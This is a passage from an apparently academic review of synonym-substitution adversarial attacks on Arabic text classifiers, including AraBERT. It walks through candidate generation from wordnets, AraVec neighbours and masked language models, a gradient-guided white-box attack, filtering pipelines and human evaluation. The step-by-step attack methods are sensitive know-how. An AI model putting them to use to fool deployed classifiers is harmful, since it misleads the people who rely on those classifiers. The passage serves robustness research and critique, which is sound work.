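1. Detach the clitics. A segmenter splits the word into *wa* "and", *al* "the" and *mawqiʿ*. It has to recognise that the initial *w* is a clitic here, unlike the *w* of *waraqa* "sheet of paper".
2. Find the lemma. *Mawqiʿ* is already in its dictionary form, a masculine singular noun. For the plural *mawāqiʿ*, the program would have to recover the singular and remember that the text had a plural.
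3. Choose the sense. *Mawqiʿ* can be a physical location or a website. The rest of the review is about a hotel room, which points to the location.
4. Look up synonyms. Suppose the synset for this sense contains *makān* "place". The website sense might have led to *ṣafḥa* "page".
5. Inflect the substitute. The original is singular, so *makān* stays as it is. A plural would require *amākin*.
6. Reattach the clitics. "And", "the" and *makān* make والمكان (*wa-l-makān*).

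The review now reads "the room is clean and the place excellent". The grammar is correct without changing *mumtāz* "excellent", because *makān* "place" is masculine too. The meaning has shifted a little, since "the place" could be the whole hotel.

The last two steps are harder for other words. Reda, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) calculate in *YallaMorph* that an Arabic noun can have up to 54 forms before any clitics are added. With clitics, the 19,844 nouns in their lexicon could produce as many as 2.7 billion forms. Joining the parts can also change the spelling. For example, the Arabic for "for the committees" is written with two *l*s in a row, although its parts contain three.

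Reda and colleagues asked large language models to produce specified word forms and found that the models did poorly on rare words and words with clitics. The correct answers came from CamelMorph, a program that builds forms from a lexicon and rules. An attacker could use the same program for steps 5 and 6, but it needs the right lemma and grammatical features, so a mistake in an earlier step would produce a correctly formed but wrong word.

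### When one replacement forces another

Suppose the attacker replaces *al-ghurfa* "the room" with *al-makān* "the place". *Ghurfa* is feminine and *makān* is masculine, so the adjective has to change as well.

| Version | Arabic | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Original | الغرفة نظيفة والموقع ممتاز | correct |
| Only the noun changed | المكان نظيفة والموقع ممتاز | wrong: masculine noun, feminine adjective |
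| Noun and adjective changed | المكان نظيف والموقع ممتاز | correct |

The correct version changes two of the four written words, although the attacker chose to replace only one. A longer review could require more changes. If it went on to praise "its window", for example, the "its" attached to "window" would have to become masculine too. To make these changes automatically, a program needs to work out which words depend on the noun.

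Agreement also makes the result harder to interpret. In the invented scores used earlier for this review, "the room" counted for far less than "clean". But if the attacker replaces the noun with a masculine one and makes the adjective agree, both words change, and either could be responsible for a change in the label. If the attacker leaves the adjective feminine, the grammatical error could also be the cause.

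Accepting only substitutes of the same gender and number avoids most of these problems. The feminine *ḥujra*, another word for "room", would leave *naẓīfa* unchanged and is closer in meaning than "place". But this rule leaves even fewer candidates in wordnets that average only 1.5 words per synset.

### Words written without their vowels

Step 2 relied on the program reading موقع as *mawqiʿ* "location". Without vowel marks, the same letters can also spell *muwaqqiʿ* "signatory" and *muwaqqaʿ* "signed". A part-of-speech tagger may rule out "signed", which is an adjective, but not "signatory", which is a noun like "location". A program that looks up only the letters can therefore offer synonyms for "signatory" when the text means "location".

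*Arabic WordNet 4.0* has full vowel marks on its lemmas, which distinguish words that are otherwise spelled the same. Reviews and tweets rarely have these marks, so the attacker has to either remove them from the wordnet or restore them in the text. Removing them makes every word findable but merges different words. Restoring them keeps the words distinct, but a wrongly guessed vowel leads to the wrong entry or to none.

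Ghanem and colleagues note that their algorithm treats two spellings of the same word as different words if their vowel marks differ. It therefore misses the connection when one dictionary prints a word with all its marks and another prints it with only some.

### Why dialect posts often have no match

An Egyptian guest might write الأوضة نضيفة (*il-ōḍa niḍīfa*) for "the room is clean". *Ōḍa* is the everyday Egyptian word for "room", and an MSA dictionary would not normally list it. *Niḍīfa* is the same adjective as MSA *naẓīfa*, but it is spelled with ض instead of ظ, so an exact search fails for that word too.

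Both the early versions of Arabic WordNet and version 4 cover only MSA, and Ghanem and colleagues leave the dialects to future work. A larger MSA wordnet would not supply replacements for dialect words such as *ōḍa*, and even a dialect dictionary would have to include several spellings of each word.

Matching a dialect word to the wrong MSA entry can be worse than finding no match. In Saudi Arabia, *naẓīfa marra* means "very clean", but in MSA *marra* means "once" or "a time", so a lookup would return synonyms for "occasion". Even a correct MSA synonym may sound out of place in a dialect sentence, as "the chamber is clean" would in a casual English review.

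Missing entries can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. If the attacker finds no replacement for any important word in a post, the post and its classification stay the same. Such posts count as failed attacks unless the study reports them separately.

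## Finding replacements among neighbouring word vectors

Word vectors can supply candidate replacements for words that no Arabic dictionary lists. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns for a word from the words around it in a large collection of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, so an attacker can treat the words with the nearest vectors as synonyms.

### How vectors stand in for a thesaurus

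Word2vec is the best-known program for learning such vectors. In one of its two versions, continuous bag-of-words, it predicts a missing word from the words around it and adjusts the vectors to improve the prediction. In "the room is ___ and the location excellent", the gap could hold "clean", "spacious" or "quiet". After word2vec has trained on many sentences like this, the three words have similar vectors.

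The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

AraVec, which Soliman, Eissa and El-Beltagy released in 2017, is a set of word2vec vectors for Arabic. One version was trained on tweets and has 300 numbers per word. This version should cover many dialect words that MSA wordnets leave out, such as Egyptian *ōḍa* "room". If a written form such as *wa-l-mawqiʿ* "and the location" is common enough to have its own vector, its neighbours may already have "and" and "the" attached, so the attacker does not need to add them.

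Word2vec gives each written form only one vector, even if it has several meanings. The vector for موقع mixes the contexts of "location", "website" and "signatory". AraVec also merges some spellings, for example by replacing the feminine ending ة with the letter ه. This turns كتابة (*kitāba*, "writing") into كتابه, also the spelling of "his book". The two words then share a vector and a list of neighbours.

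### Why near neighbours are often not synonyms

Opposites fit the same contexts too. "Dirty" fills the gap in the hotel review as easily as "clean", so their vectors can be close neighbours. TextFooler's adjusted vectors avoid some of these matches.

Mohammed points out in *Extracting Word Synonyms from Text using Neural Approaches* that words with similar vectors can be related in meaning without being synonyms, or can merely be associated. "Pupil" and "school" occur in the same kinds of text, but neither can replace the other.

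Arabic adds a difficulty because one root produces many words that occur in similar contexts. Sarabtah (2026), in *Arabic Synonyms Extraction using Singular Value Decomposition and Self-Organizing Maps*, illustrates this with *taʿlīm* "education". Its root also produces *ʿilm* "knowledge", *muʿallim* "teacher" and *taʿlīmī* "educational", which are related but don't mean the same. The closest substitutes, such as *tadrīs* "teaching", come from other roots.

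Sarabtah lists the 15 nearest neighbours of *taʿlīm* by cosine similarity and treats five of them as synonyms. Three others share its root. These are "educational", "teacher" and *taʿlīm* itself, which probably appears because the program reduced an inflected form to its stem. The other seven, including "pupil", "professor" and "sons", have different roots. In this list, more of the false synonyms came from association than from shared roots. The thesis is inconsistent about whether the program had already removed repeated stems, so the unfiltered list may have contained more forms of *taʿlīm*.

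A minimum cosine similarity would not separate the good neighbours from the bad. "Pupil" scores 0.913 and "teaching" 0.912, while "professor" and "nurturing" both score 0.881. All 15 scores lie between 0.881 and 0.922.

Sarabtah took these vectors from AraBERT rather than word2vec, but computed a single vector for each word in advance. A word therefore had the same candidate replacements in every sentence, as it would with AraVec.

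### Attempts to clean up the neighbours

In *SynoExtractor*, Al-Matham, Al-Khalifa and Uddin (2021) used linguistic rules to filter word2vec neighbours. They trained the vectors on a corpus of classical Arabic and on Gigaword, a collection of news text. They compared the output with the Almaany thesaurus, and two Arabic linguists also judged it.

| Corpus | Mean average precision with the rules | Improvement over cosine alone |
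|---|---|---|
| Classical Arabic | 0.605 | 21% |
| Gigaword | 0.748 | 25% |

Mean average precision rewards a program for placing correct synonyms near the top of its list, but does not measure the share of listed words that are correct. Suppose a thesaurus gives two synonyms for a word, and a program ranks them first and third in a list of ten. The precision is 1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, which averages 0.83, although eight of the ten words are wrong. The scores therefore show that rules help, but not how many false synonyms an attacker would still find in a list of ten.

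Sarabtah tried to improve the ranking without hand-written rules, in three stages:

1. Take the 200 words nearest to the target and compute the cosine between every pair, including the target. This gives a table of 201 rows and 201 columns.
2. Apply singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into patterns ordered by strength. Keep only the strongest *k* patterns, with *k* between 10 and 40, so that each word has *k* numbers.
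3. Arrange the words on a self-organising map, here a grid of 25 cells on which words with similar numbers land close together. Collect words from the target's cell and then from the cells around it until there are 15 with different stems, and rank them by their original cosine.

Lebboss, Bernard and colleagues had earlier clustered Arabic word vectors with a self-organising map and compared the clusters with the synsets of Arabic WordNet.

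Sarabtah's method changed the top five for *taʿlīm* as follows. The numbers in brackets are closeness weights from 0 to 1, which an expert assigned using dictionaries.

| Rank | Cosine alone | Sarabtah's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | educational (0) | teaching (1.00) |
| 2 | education (0) | enlightenment (0.85) |
| 3 | pupil (0) | sons (0) |
| 4 | teaching (1.00) | guidance (0.50) |
| 5 | upbringing (0.65) | nurturing (0.60) |
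| Average | 0.33 | 0.59 |

The new list is better, but "sons" is still third, and "television" and "clothing" appear further down. An attacker who accepted all 15 words would produce some nonsensical sentences.

The weights also depend on debatable decisions. Words derived from the target are supposed to get 0, but *madlūl* "signified" gets 0.90 as a synonym of *dalāla* "signification", which has the same root. Some words with a shared root are evidently close enough in meaning to count as synonyms, so a filter that removed all words with the target's root would lose useful candidates.

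Sarabtah tested 157 target words at 16 values of *k*, measured the results with a separate sentence-similarity model, and describes the overall gain as "modest but consistent". The 15 worked examples are less representative because each uses a different value of *k*. They are also all nouns, so they provide little evidence about adjectives, where opposites are a greater risk.

### An attack that follows the gradient to a neighbour

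Radman and Duwairi used unfiltered AraVec neighbours in *Towards a robust deep learning framework for Arabic sentiment analysis*. Their attack is white-box because it uses the victim model's gradients to choose among the neighbours.

1. List the neighbours. For every word in AraVec, compute its cosine with every other word and keep the ten highest. This happens once, before the attack.
2. Compute the loss. Run the review through the victim model and measure the error against the correct label.
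3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input vectors. It points in the direction that increases the error fastest.
4. Shift the input. Scale the gradient to the same length as the input and add it.
5. Return to real words. The shifted vectors match no actual words, so replace each word with whichever of its ten neighbours has the highest cosine with the shifted vector.
6. Run the altered review through the model and record the prediction.

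If x is the input, y its correct label and L the loss, step 4 is

x′ = x + ‖x‖₂ · ∇ₓL(x, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂

For a word w with the neighbour list N(w), step 5 then chooses

w′ = the v in N(w) with the highest cos(x′_w, v)

where x′_w is the part of x′ that belongs to w.

In an invented example with two numbers per vector, the model correctly labels the hotel review positive, and the vector for *mumtāz* "excellent" is (1, 0). The gradient for this word is (0, 0.02), so the loss grows as the second number rises. Scaling the gradient to length 1 gives (0, 1), and adding that to the word's vector gives the shifted vector, (1, 1).

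| Listed neighbour | Vector | Cosine with "excellent" | Cosine with the shifted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| *rāʾiʿ* "wonderful" | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| *jayyid* "good" | (0.92, 0.38) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| *sayyiʾ* "bad" | (0.69, 0.72) | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The attack chooses "bad", the worst synonym of the three. For a positive review, the gradient tends to point towards words that the model associates with negative reviews. If an antonym is among the ten neighbours, the attack is therefore more likely than a random choice to select it. The model's new answer would then be correct for the altered review, but the test would count it as an error.

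### What the procedure leaves out

The attack skips most of the four-step scheme described earlier. It doesn't rank the words, check their part of speech or compare the meaning of the two sentences. It also changes all the words at once instead of stopping when the label changes.

As the algorithm is written, it cannot leave a word alone, because the list of neighbours excludes the word itself. Every word with a list should therefore change. The translated examples suggest otherwise, or at least that some replacements were very slight:

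| Original | Altered |
|---|---|
| Beautiful book | Interesting book |
| Conventional | Outdated |
| Disgusting details | Your details are unpleasant |

In another example, "wonderful" becomes "enjoyable" in a comment praising the Egyptian writer Tawfiq al-Hakim. His name and the word "book" stay the same in the English translation, so the program either kept those words or replaced them with variants that have the same translation. Radman and Duwairi measure the effect on the models but not how many words the program changed.

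The examples also show the faults of neighbour lists. "Details" becomes "your details", which is another form of the same word and changes who the review addresses. "Outdated" is harsher than "conventional", and a book can be interesting without being beautiful. The paper reports no human check of the replacements, so there is no estimate of how many altered reviews kept their meaning.

The formula also doesn't specify whether the program scales the gradient separately for each word or once for the whole review. Scaling separately moves every word by the length of its own vector, while scaling once moves influential words much further than the rest. The two versions could choose different neighbours.

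### Results on book reviews

Radman and Duwairi tested the attack on LABR, a collection of more than 63,000 Arabic book reviews with ratings from 1 to 5. They counted ratings of 4 and 5 as positive and 1 and 2 as negative, and left out reviews rated 3. They used a subset balanced between positive and negative reviews and removed reviews longer than 128 tokens, which left 9,981 reviews for training and 2,902 for testing.

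They trained seven small models. LSTM and GRU networks process a text word by word and carry information forward, while a convolutional network (CNN) looks for patterns in short runs of words. An attention network works on the same principle as a transformer. The other three models put a convolutional layer in front of an LSTM, GRU or attention network. The table gives the models' accuracy on the test reviews after ordinary training, without the defences tested later in the study.

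| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 82.4% | 57.6% | 24.8 |
| GRU | 81.9% | 60.6% | 21.3 |
| CNN | 78.9% | 59.9% | 19.0 |
| Attention | 77.7% | 66.2% | 11.5 |
| LSTM with CNN | 81.9% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| GRU with CNN | 80.9% | 54.6% | 26.3 |
| Attention with CNN | 79.0% | 57.7% | 21.3 |

The attack pushed the accuracy of the LSTM with a convolutional layer slightly below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The plain attention network lost the least accuracy, but it also started with the lowest. Adding a convolutional layer to it nearly doubled the drop, so the results don't show that attention in general protects a model.

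It is also unclear how much of the damage came from following the gradient, because the study doesn't compare the attack with one that picks from the same ten neighbours at random. Replacing many words with imperfect synonyms could lower accuracy even without any information about the model.

A better search might do more damage with the same lists of neighbours, because the attack never tests which of the ten neighbours raises the loss most. Radman and Duwairi call the gradient step an approximation of the worst attack and the neighbour search a second approximation.

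The two attention-based models are not comparable to AraBERT or MARBERT. Each had only two attention layers, which Radman and Duwairi trained from scratch on the 9,981 reviews. The only pre-trained part was the AraVec vectors, which stayed fixed during training. Radman and Duwairi suggest that the small amount of training data limited the attention models' performance.

The fixed vectors also made this form of attack possible, because the victim models and the neighbour lists shared them. AraBERT has its own vectors for pieces of words, so an attacker could not directly compare AraBERT's shifted input with AraVec's neighbours. The lists would still work in a black-box attack that submitted each neighbour in turn. But when Alajmi and colleagues attacked pre-trained transformers, they took replacements from a masked language model, which can use the rest of the sentence to choose a word.

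## Finding replacements with a masked language model

If an attacker hides the last word of the hotel review, الغرفة نظيفة والموقع ___ ("the room is clean and the location ___"), AraBERT v0.2 returns a probability for each entry in its vocabulary. The attacker takes the most likely entries as candidates and needs no thesaurus. Because the model learned from ordinary text, its candidates tend to have the right inflection for the sentence. After the masculine *mawqiʿ* "location", masculine adjectives should rank above feminine ones. The model can also suggest replacements for any word, even a dialect word such as *ōḍa* "room" that an MSA dictionary lacks, although a model trained mostly on MSA will tend to suggest MSA words.

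Li and colleagues chose BERT for their English attack because it takes context into account, unlike a dictionary or word vectors. The method is also fast, because one run of the model gives candidates for every position in the text. On English film reviews, their attack took 16.0 seconds per text, compared with 42.4 for TextFooler.

### Why the likeliest words are often wrong

A masked language model learns which words fit a gap, so it can suggest "bad" or "closed" as a replacement for "excellent" in a description of a location. Li and colleagues tried to keep the predictions closer to the original by leaving the target word visible. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", the remaining words fit "dog" just as well. If "cat" is visible, the predictions also depend on that word.

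Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured the difference on English news texts. They took words that TextFooler had replaced, collected 30 candidates for each from three sources, and sorted the candidates using WordNet. The table gives the average number of each type among the 30.

| Source of candidates | Synonyms in the right sense | Synonyms in another sense | Opposites | Forms of the same word | Other words |
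|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, target hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, target visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |
| TextFooler's word vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |

When the target word was hidden, BERT supplied about one synonym in the right sense for every twelve words. Leaving the target visible improved this but also produced more antonyms. For "sets" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date", the candidates included "google" and "estimated" when the word was hidden, and "establishes" and "announces" when it was visible.

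These counts are strict because Chiang and Lee treated every word outside WordNet's lists as "other", and nobody checked by hand whether some of those words would have worked. AraBERT did better in Naser's test, which used lists of substitutes written by people, but almost three quarters of the words it returned were still not on the lists. An attack that uses a masked language model therefore depends on its filters to remove unsuitable words.

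### The pipeline of Alshahrani and colleagues

Like Li and colleagues, Alshahrani and colleagues took candidates from a masked language model, and they added the two filters from TextFooler. They ran the attack on HARD, which contains Booking.com hotel reviews written mostly in MSA, and on MSDA, which contains social media posts written mostly in dialect.

Let x be the text, F the victim model and w the word with the highest importance score.

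1. Propose candidates. AraBERT v0.2 receives x and the position of w, and returns the 50 likeliest words for that position.
2. Check the part of speech. A CAMeLBERT tagger receives w and the 50 candidates. Only candidates with the same tag as w remain.
3. Check the meaning. For each remaining candidate c, the program builds the text x_c, with c in place of w. A sentence encoder turns x and x_c into the vectors e(x) and e(x_c). The text x_c remains if cos(e(x), e(x_c)) ≥ 0.80.
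4. Query the victim model with each remaining text. If F(x_c) ≠ F(x), then x_c is an adversarial example and the attack stops. Otherwise, the attack returns to step 1 with the next word.

The encoder in step 3 is a multilingual version of MPNet, a relative of BERT. It was trained on parallel texts in more than 50 languages.

Alshahrani and colleagues do not specify which candidate the attack uses if several change the label, or whether it keeps a candidate in the text if none does. When several change the label, TextFooler picks the one with the highest similarity score.

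In the hotel review, *mumtāz* "excellent" had the highest importance score, so the attack starts with that word. The table shows the results of applying the filters to six candidates. The candidates, similarity scores and labels are invented.

| Candidate | Tag | Similarity | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *rāʾiʿ* "wonderful" | adjective | 0.96 | Excellent |
| *rāʾiʿa* "wonderful", feminine | adjective | 0.95 | Excellent |
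| *jayyid* "good" | adjective | 0.94 | Good |
| *sayyiʾ* "bad" | adjective | 0.87 | Fair |
| *mughlaq* "closed" | adjective | 0.74 | rejected in step 3 |
| *hunāk* "there" | adverb | – | rejected in step 2 |

Both "good" and "bad" change the label. Under TextFooler's rule, the attack chooses "good" because its similarity score is higher, and the review becomes "the room is clean and the location good".

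Two other candidates should not have passed the filters. "Bad" reverses the meaning, and the feminine *rāʾiʿa* does not agree with the masculine *mawqiʿ*. BERT-ATTACK includes a step for removing antonyms, but Alshahrani and colleagues do not describe one, even though both of their datasets have sentiment or rating labels.

They call the performance of their pretrained models a "bottleneck" for both the attack's effectiveness and the quality of the altered texts.

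### When a word has several pieces

AraBERT predicts entries in its vocabulary, some of which are fragments that cannot stand alone as words. The target word may also consist of several pieces. If the vocabulary does not contain والموقع (*wa-l-mawqiʿ*, "and the location") as a whole, the model makes a separate prediction for each piece.

Li and colleagues handled words of several pieces by combining the predictions for each piece. If a word has t pieces and the model returns K predictions for each, there are Kᵗ combinations. With 50 predictions per piece, a two-piece word has 2,500 combinations and a three-piece word has 125,000. They ranked the combinations by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, and kept the K most probable.

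In English, this extra work made only a small difference. When Li and colleagues skipped words split into several pieces, BERT's accuracy after the attack on Yelp business reviews was 7.1% instead of 5.1%. Skipping them could weaken an attack more in Arabic, because attached clitics multiply the number of written forms and a fixed-size vocabulary can hold only some of them.

Alshahrani and colleagues do not explain how they handled fragments and words split into several pieces, or whether they masked the target word. If their program replaced only one piece of a word, the result might not be a real word. The tagger might not catch this, since it assigns a tag to any string.

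A replacement can also drop the original word's clitics. If AraBERT returned *al-makān* "the place" for *wa-l-mawqiʿ* "and the location", the review would lose its "and". AraBERT v0.2 was trained on text with the clitics attached, so it can return *wa-l-makān* "and the place", but only if that form is in its vocabulary or the attacker combines subword pieces.

### What the part-of-speech check misses

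CAMeL Lab's *CAMeLBERT-CA POS-EGY Model* page describes the tagger as a model for Egyptian Arabic. Its developers fine-tuned the classical Arabic CAMeLBERT model on ARZTB, an Egyptian dataset. The hotel reviews are mostly in MSA, so they match neither variety. One of the dialect posts that Alshahrani and colleagues print is also Levantine, not Egyptian.

It is hard to know how much this mismatch matters, because the filter only compares two tags. If the tagger gives both words the same wrong tag, a good candidate still passes. If it mislabels only one of them, the filter may reject a good substitute or accept a bad one. Alshahrani and colleagues do not report the tagger's accuracy on their texts. They also do not say whether they tagged each candidate within the sentence or alone, though a word without vowel marks is harder to tag alone.

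Even a correct tag would not guarantee agreement. In the sample output from CAMeL Lab, the tag for an adjective is "adj", with no gender or number. The filter therefore cannot distinguish *rāʾiʿ* from *rāʾiʿa*, and it would miss the kind of agreement error that Alshemali and Kalita introduced on purpose in 2019.

The masked language model gives some protection against agreement errors because it predicts replacements from the rest of the sentence. If the attacker replaces *al-ghurfa* "the room", the feminine adjective *naẓīfa* "clean" remains in the input and makes feminine nouns more likely. The protection is probably weaker near the bottom of a list of 50 candidates, where the words fit the sentence less well.

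An attacker could add a grammar checker, but English results suggest that it would catch only some of the ungrammatical replacements. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which the checker LanguageTool had found no errors, and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text.

### Where the 0.80 threshold comes from

Alshahrani and colleagues write that they set the similarity threshold to 0.80, as Jin and colleagues had done. But Jin and colleagues give no value for the sentence threshold in their paper. They do give 0.7 as the minimum similarity between two word vectors, which is a different check. Chiang and Lee list TextFooler's sentence threshold as 0.878.

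Even the correct threshold would not carry over directly, because TextFooler used the Universal Sentence Encoder, an English model, and different encoders can give the same pair of sentences different scores. A threshold needs to be tested with the encoder and language the attacker will use.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, show how to set a similarity threshold using human ratings. They generated altered English texts at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, and ten people rated whether each text kept the original meaning. On average, the raters agreed that it did at 0.98. That threshold applies to the BERT-based encoder they used, so it does not prove that 0.80 is too low for MPNet. The same experiment with Arabic readers could settle whether it is, but Alshahrani and colleagues describe no such calibration.

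The table compares the filters. The thresholds for TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK come from Chiang and Lee.

| Attack | Language | Candidates per word | Part-of-speech check | Minimum sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | English | 50 | yes | 0.878 |
| BERT-ATTACK | English | 48 | no | 0.70 or lower, depending on the dataset |
| TextFooler, tightened by Morris and colleagues | English | 50 | yes | 0.98 |
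| Alshahrani and colleagues | Arabic | 50 | yes | 0.80 |
| Alajmi and colleagues | Arabic | not given | none described | none described |

An attack's success rate can depend mostly on its filters. When Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds for sentences and words and added a grammar checker, its success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The word filter, which required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old word and the new one, had the largest effect. On film reviews, the success rate was 10.6% with all the filters, 28.7% without the sentence filter, and 52.9% without the word filter. The Arabic pipeline has no filter that compares the old and new words directly.

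Raising the sentence-similarity threshold may not remove the worst candidates. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in English news texts and measured how similar each altered text was to the original. Texts with antonyms scored about as high as texts with synonyms, and even random common words left the score at roughly 0.80 or above. Other encoders gave similar results. They tested only English, but if multilingual MPNet behaves the same way on Arabic, a threshold of 0.80 would reject few candidates.

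Their result also weakens an argument for large candidate lists. Li and colleagues found that similarity fell by less than 2% as they allowed more candidates per word, and concluded that the candidates were all reasonable. But the drop would be just as small if the encoder were largely insensitive to wrong words.

Text length affects the filter too. TextFooler compares only the changed word and the seven words on either side of it, while Alshahrani and colleagues appear to compare whole texts. In a long text, one changed word has little effect on the vector. The hotel reviews average about 20 words, with a maximum of 503, and the social media posts average 10. The threshold is therefore probably stricter for the posts, which may be one reason the attack succeeded on fewer of them. Alshahrani and colleagues instead attribute the difference to dialects having fewer rules of grammar and spelling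 than MSA.

### A version ordered by SHAP

Alajmi and colleagues also took replacements from AraBERT, but chose the target words by their SHAP values. They describe no part-of-speech check or minimum similarity. They measured similarity after the attack, which shows how much the texts changed but does not filter any out. Without these checks, "closed" and "there" could reach the classifier along with "wonderful" in the hotel review.

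The way they prepared the text could make substitution easier. If the attack worked on Farasa's segments, it could replace *mawqiʿ* and leave "and" and "the" in place. It could also replace the stem of *naẓīfa* and keep the feminine ending, so that the new adjective would still agree with "room". But a stem and an ending do not always form a correct word. Alajmi and colleagues also do not state whether AraBERT received segments or whole words.

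The number of words replaced is also unclear. One passage describes selecting the single most influential token, but the printed example changes two words. For MARBERT and XLM-T, the perturbation rate was above 80%, which suggests the attack often replaced most of a tweet.

The average cosine similarity between the original and altered texts ranged from 0.25 to 0.38, depending on the victim model. Alajmi and colleagues do not name the model that produced the vectors, so these scores are not directly comparable with the 0.80 threshold. But the gap is wide enough that a filter like that of Alshahrani and colleagues would probably have rejected many of these texts.

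## Whether the changed text keeps its grammar, meaning and label

An attack exposes a mistake only if a competent reader would still give the altered text its original label. If an attacker turns "the room is clean" into "the room is dirty" and the classifier switches from positive to negative, the classifier is right. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, call this condition validity. Let h(X) be the label that such a reader gives to a text X. If Y is the correct label of the original text X, then the altered text X′ shows an error by the victim model F when

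F(X) = Y, F(X′) ≠ Y and h(X′) = Y

Attacks check grammar and meaning automatically, but a word substitution can preserve both and still change the label, as the table shows for the review "the room is clean and the location excellent".

| Change | Grammar | Meaning | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *naẓīfa* "clean" loses its feminine ending | broken | kept | kept |
| "the location" becomes *al-maṭʿam* "the restaurant" | kept | changed | kept |
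| "clean" becomes *wasikha* "dirty" | kept | reversed for the room | no longer clearly positive |
| *mumtāz* "excellent" becomes *jayyid* "good" | kept | slightly weaker | still positive, but perhaps Good instead of Excellent |

A substitution can also change the correct label while preserving the meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label. In Arabic, the same would happen in dialect identification if an attacker replaced Egyptian *ōḍa* "room" with MSA *ghurfa*.

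### How four readers rated the hotel reviews

Alshahrani and colleagues asked four native speakers, two with degrees in Arabic, to rate 150 altered hotel reviews. Fifty reviews came from attacks on AraBERT, 50 from attacks on a convolutional network and 50 from attacks on an LSTM.

The raters scored grammar from 1 (strongly incorrect) to 5 (strongly correct). They scored the original and altered reviews as two separate groups, without knowing which was which. The researchers divided the average score of the altered reviews by that of the originals. For meaning, the raters saw each altered review with its original and scored the pair from 1 (strongly dissimilar) to 5 (strongly similar). The researchers divided this average by 5.

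| Victim model | Grammar: linguists | Grammar: others | Grammar: all | Meaning: linguists | Meaning: others | Meaning: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 92% | 99% | 95.5% | 89% | 87% | 88% |
| LSTM | 94% | 95% | 94.5% | 87% | 86% | 86.5% |
| AraBERT | 98% | 98% | 98% | 91% | 86% | 88.5% |

These percentages compare average scores, so a grammar figure of 98% means that the altered reviews scored 2% lower than the originals on average, not that 98% of them were acceptable. If the originals averaged 4.5, the altered ones averaged 4.41, a total loss of 4.5 points over 50 reviews. That loss could be spread across all the reviews or come from just two that lost more than two points each. Alshahrani and colleagues don't give the underlying averages.

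In English, altered texts can get nearly the same average grammar rating as the originals even when many of them contain more errors. Jin and colleagues had people rate the grammar of film reviews, and those altered by TextFooler averaged 4.01, or 95% of the originals' 4.22. Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler on the same collection of reviews, with BERT as the victim model, and found with a grammar checker that 28.3% of the altered texts had more errors than the originals.

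The meaning score of 88.5% corresponds to an average of about 4.4 out of 5. Because the scale starts at 1, even a completely different text would get 20%. Still, the average is above the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues propose, and well above the 3.28 that their raters gave TextFooler.

The wording of the question may explain part of that difference. Morris and colleagues argue that people asked about similarity may score two texts highly if they differ by only a few words, even if the meaning has changed, so they asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. On the same collection of film reviews, TextFooler scored 0.91 out of 1 when Jin and colleagues asked about similarity, but 3.37 out of 5 when Morris and colleagues asked about preserved meaning. Alshahrani and colleagues asked whether the two texts had the same meaning, but worded the answer options in terms of similarity,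 which may have raised their scores.

They also do not report how much the four raters agreed on individual reviews. Trained linguists disagree about whether two Arabic words are synonyms, so two linguists may be too few to settle the question.

The most important omission by Alshahrani and colleagues is that they did not have people label the texts, although they adopted the questions about grammar and meaning from Jin and colleagues. When Jin and colleagues had people classify the original and altered texts, the two labels agreed for 92% of the film reviews. The hotel reviews in the Alshahrani study have four labels, so replacing "excellent" with "good" could move a review down a class even if a rater scored the two as very similar.

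The raters also saw no dialect posts. Alshahrani and colleagues explain that dialects, unlike MSA, have no clear rules for judging grammar. That is a reason to skip the grammar question, but native speakers could still have judged the posts' meaning and label.

### The four printed examples

Alshahrani and colleagues print four altered texts from the attack on AraBERT, two from each dataset.

| Dataset | Original wording | New wording | Predicted label |
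|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | exceptional | excellent | Excellent → Good |
| Hotel reviews | good | excellent | Good → Excellent |
| Dialect posts | may God have mercy on Nadine | may God protect Nadine | Negative → Positive |
| Dialect posts | may God make them last | God is there | Positive → Neutral |

The first example is the best evidence of a mistake. The classifier lowered the review's rating after the attacker replaced "exceptional" with "excellent", which is the name of the top label. "Excellent" is a little weaker, but the rest of the review is all praise, so few readers would lower the rating.

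In the second, the changed review opens with a better verdict than the original, and the classifier raises its rating, which is arguably correct. The rest of the review praises the reception, the luxury and the cleanliness, so a reader could have chosen Excellent for either version, but nothing suggests that the new prediction is wrong.

The third example changes the situation the post describes. Arabic speakers say "may God have mercy on" of someone who has died, so the original offers condolences to Nadine's family. "May God protect" is a wish for someone alive. The post still ends with "I know how difficult it is", so a reader might not call it positive, but it no longer implies a death, which was the main reason for calling it negative.

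The last example replaces a wish that good days will continue with a statement of faith, which could reasonably be labelled Neutral. The part-of-speech check should have rejected this swap, because the original word, يديمها (*yudīmhā*), is a verb with "them" attached, and the replacement, موجود (*mawjūd*, "present"), is an adjective without a pronoun. The tagger probably mislabelled one of the words.

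Only the first of the four examples is a clear classifier error. Four examples are too few to estimate a rate for the whole attack, but both dialect examples change the meaning, and no one rated the dialect texts.

### When most of a tweet changes

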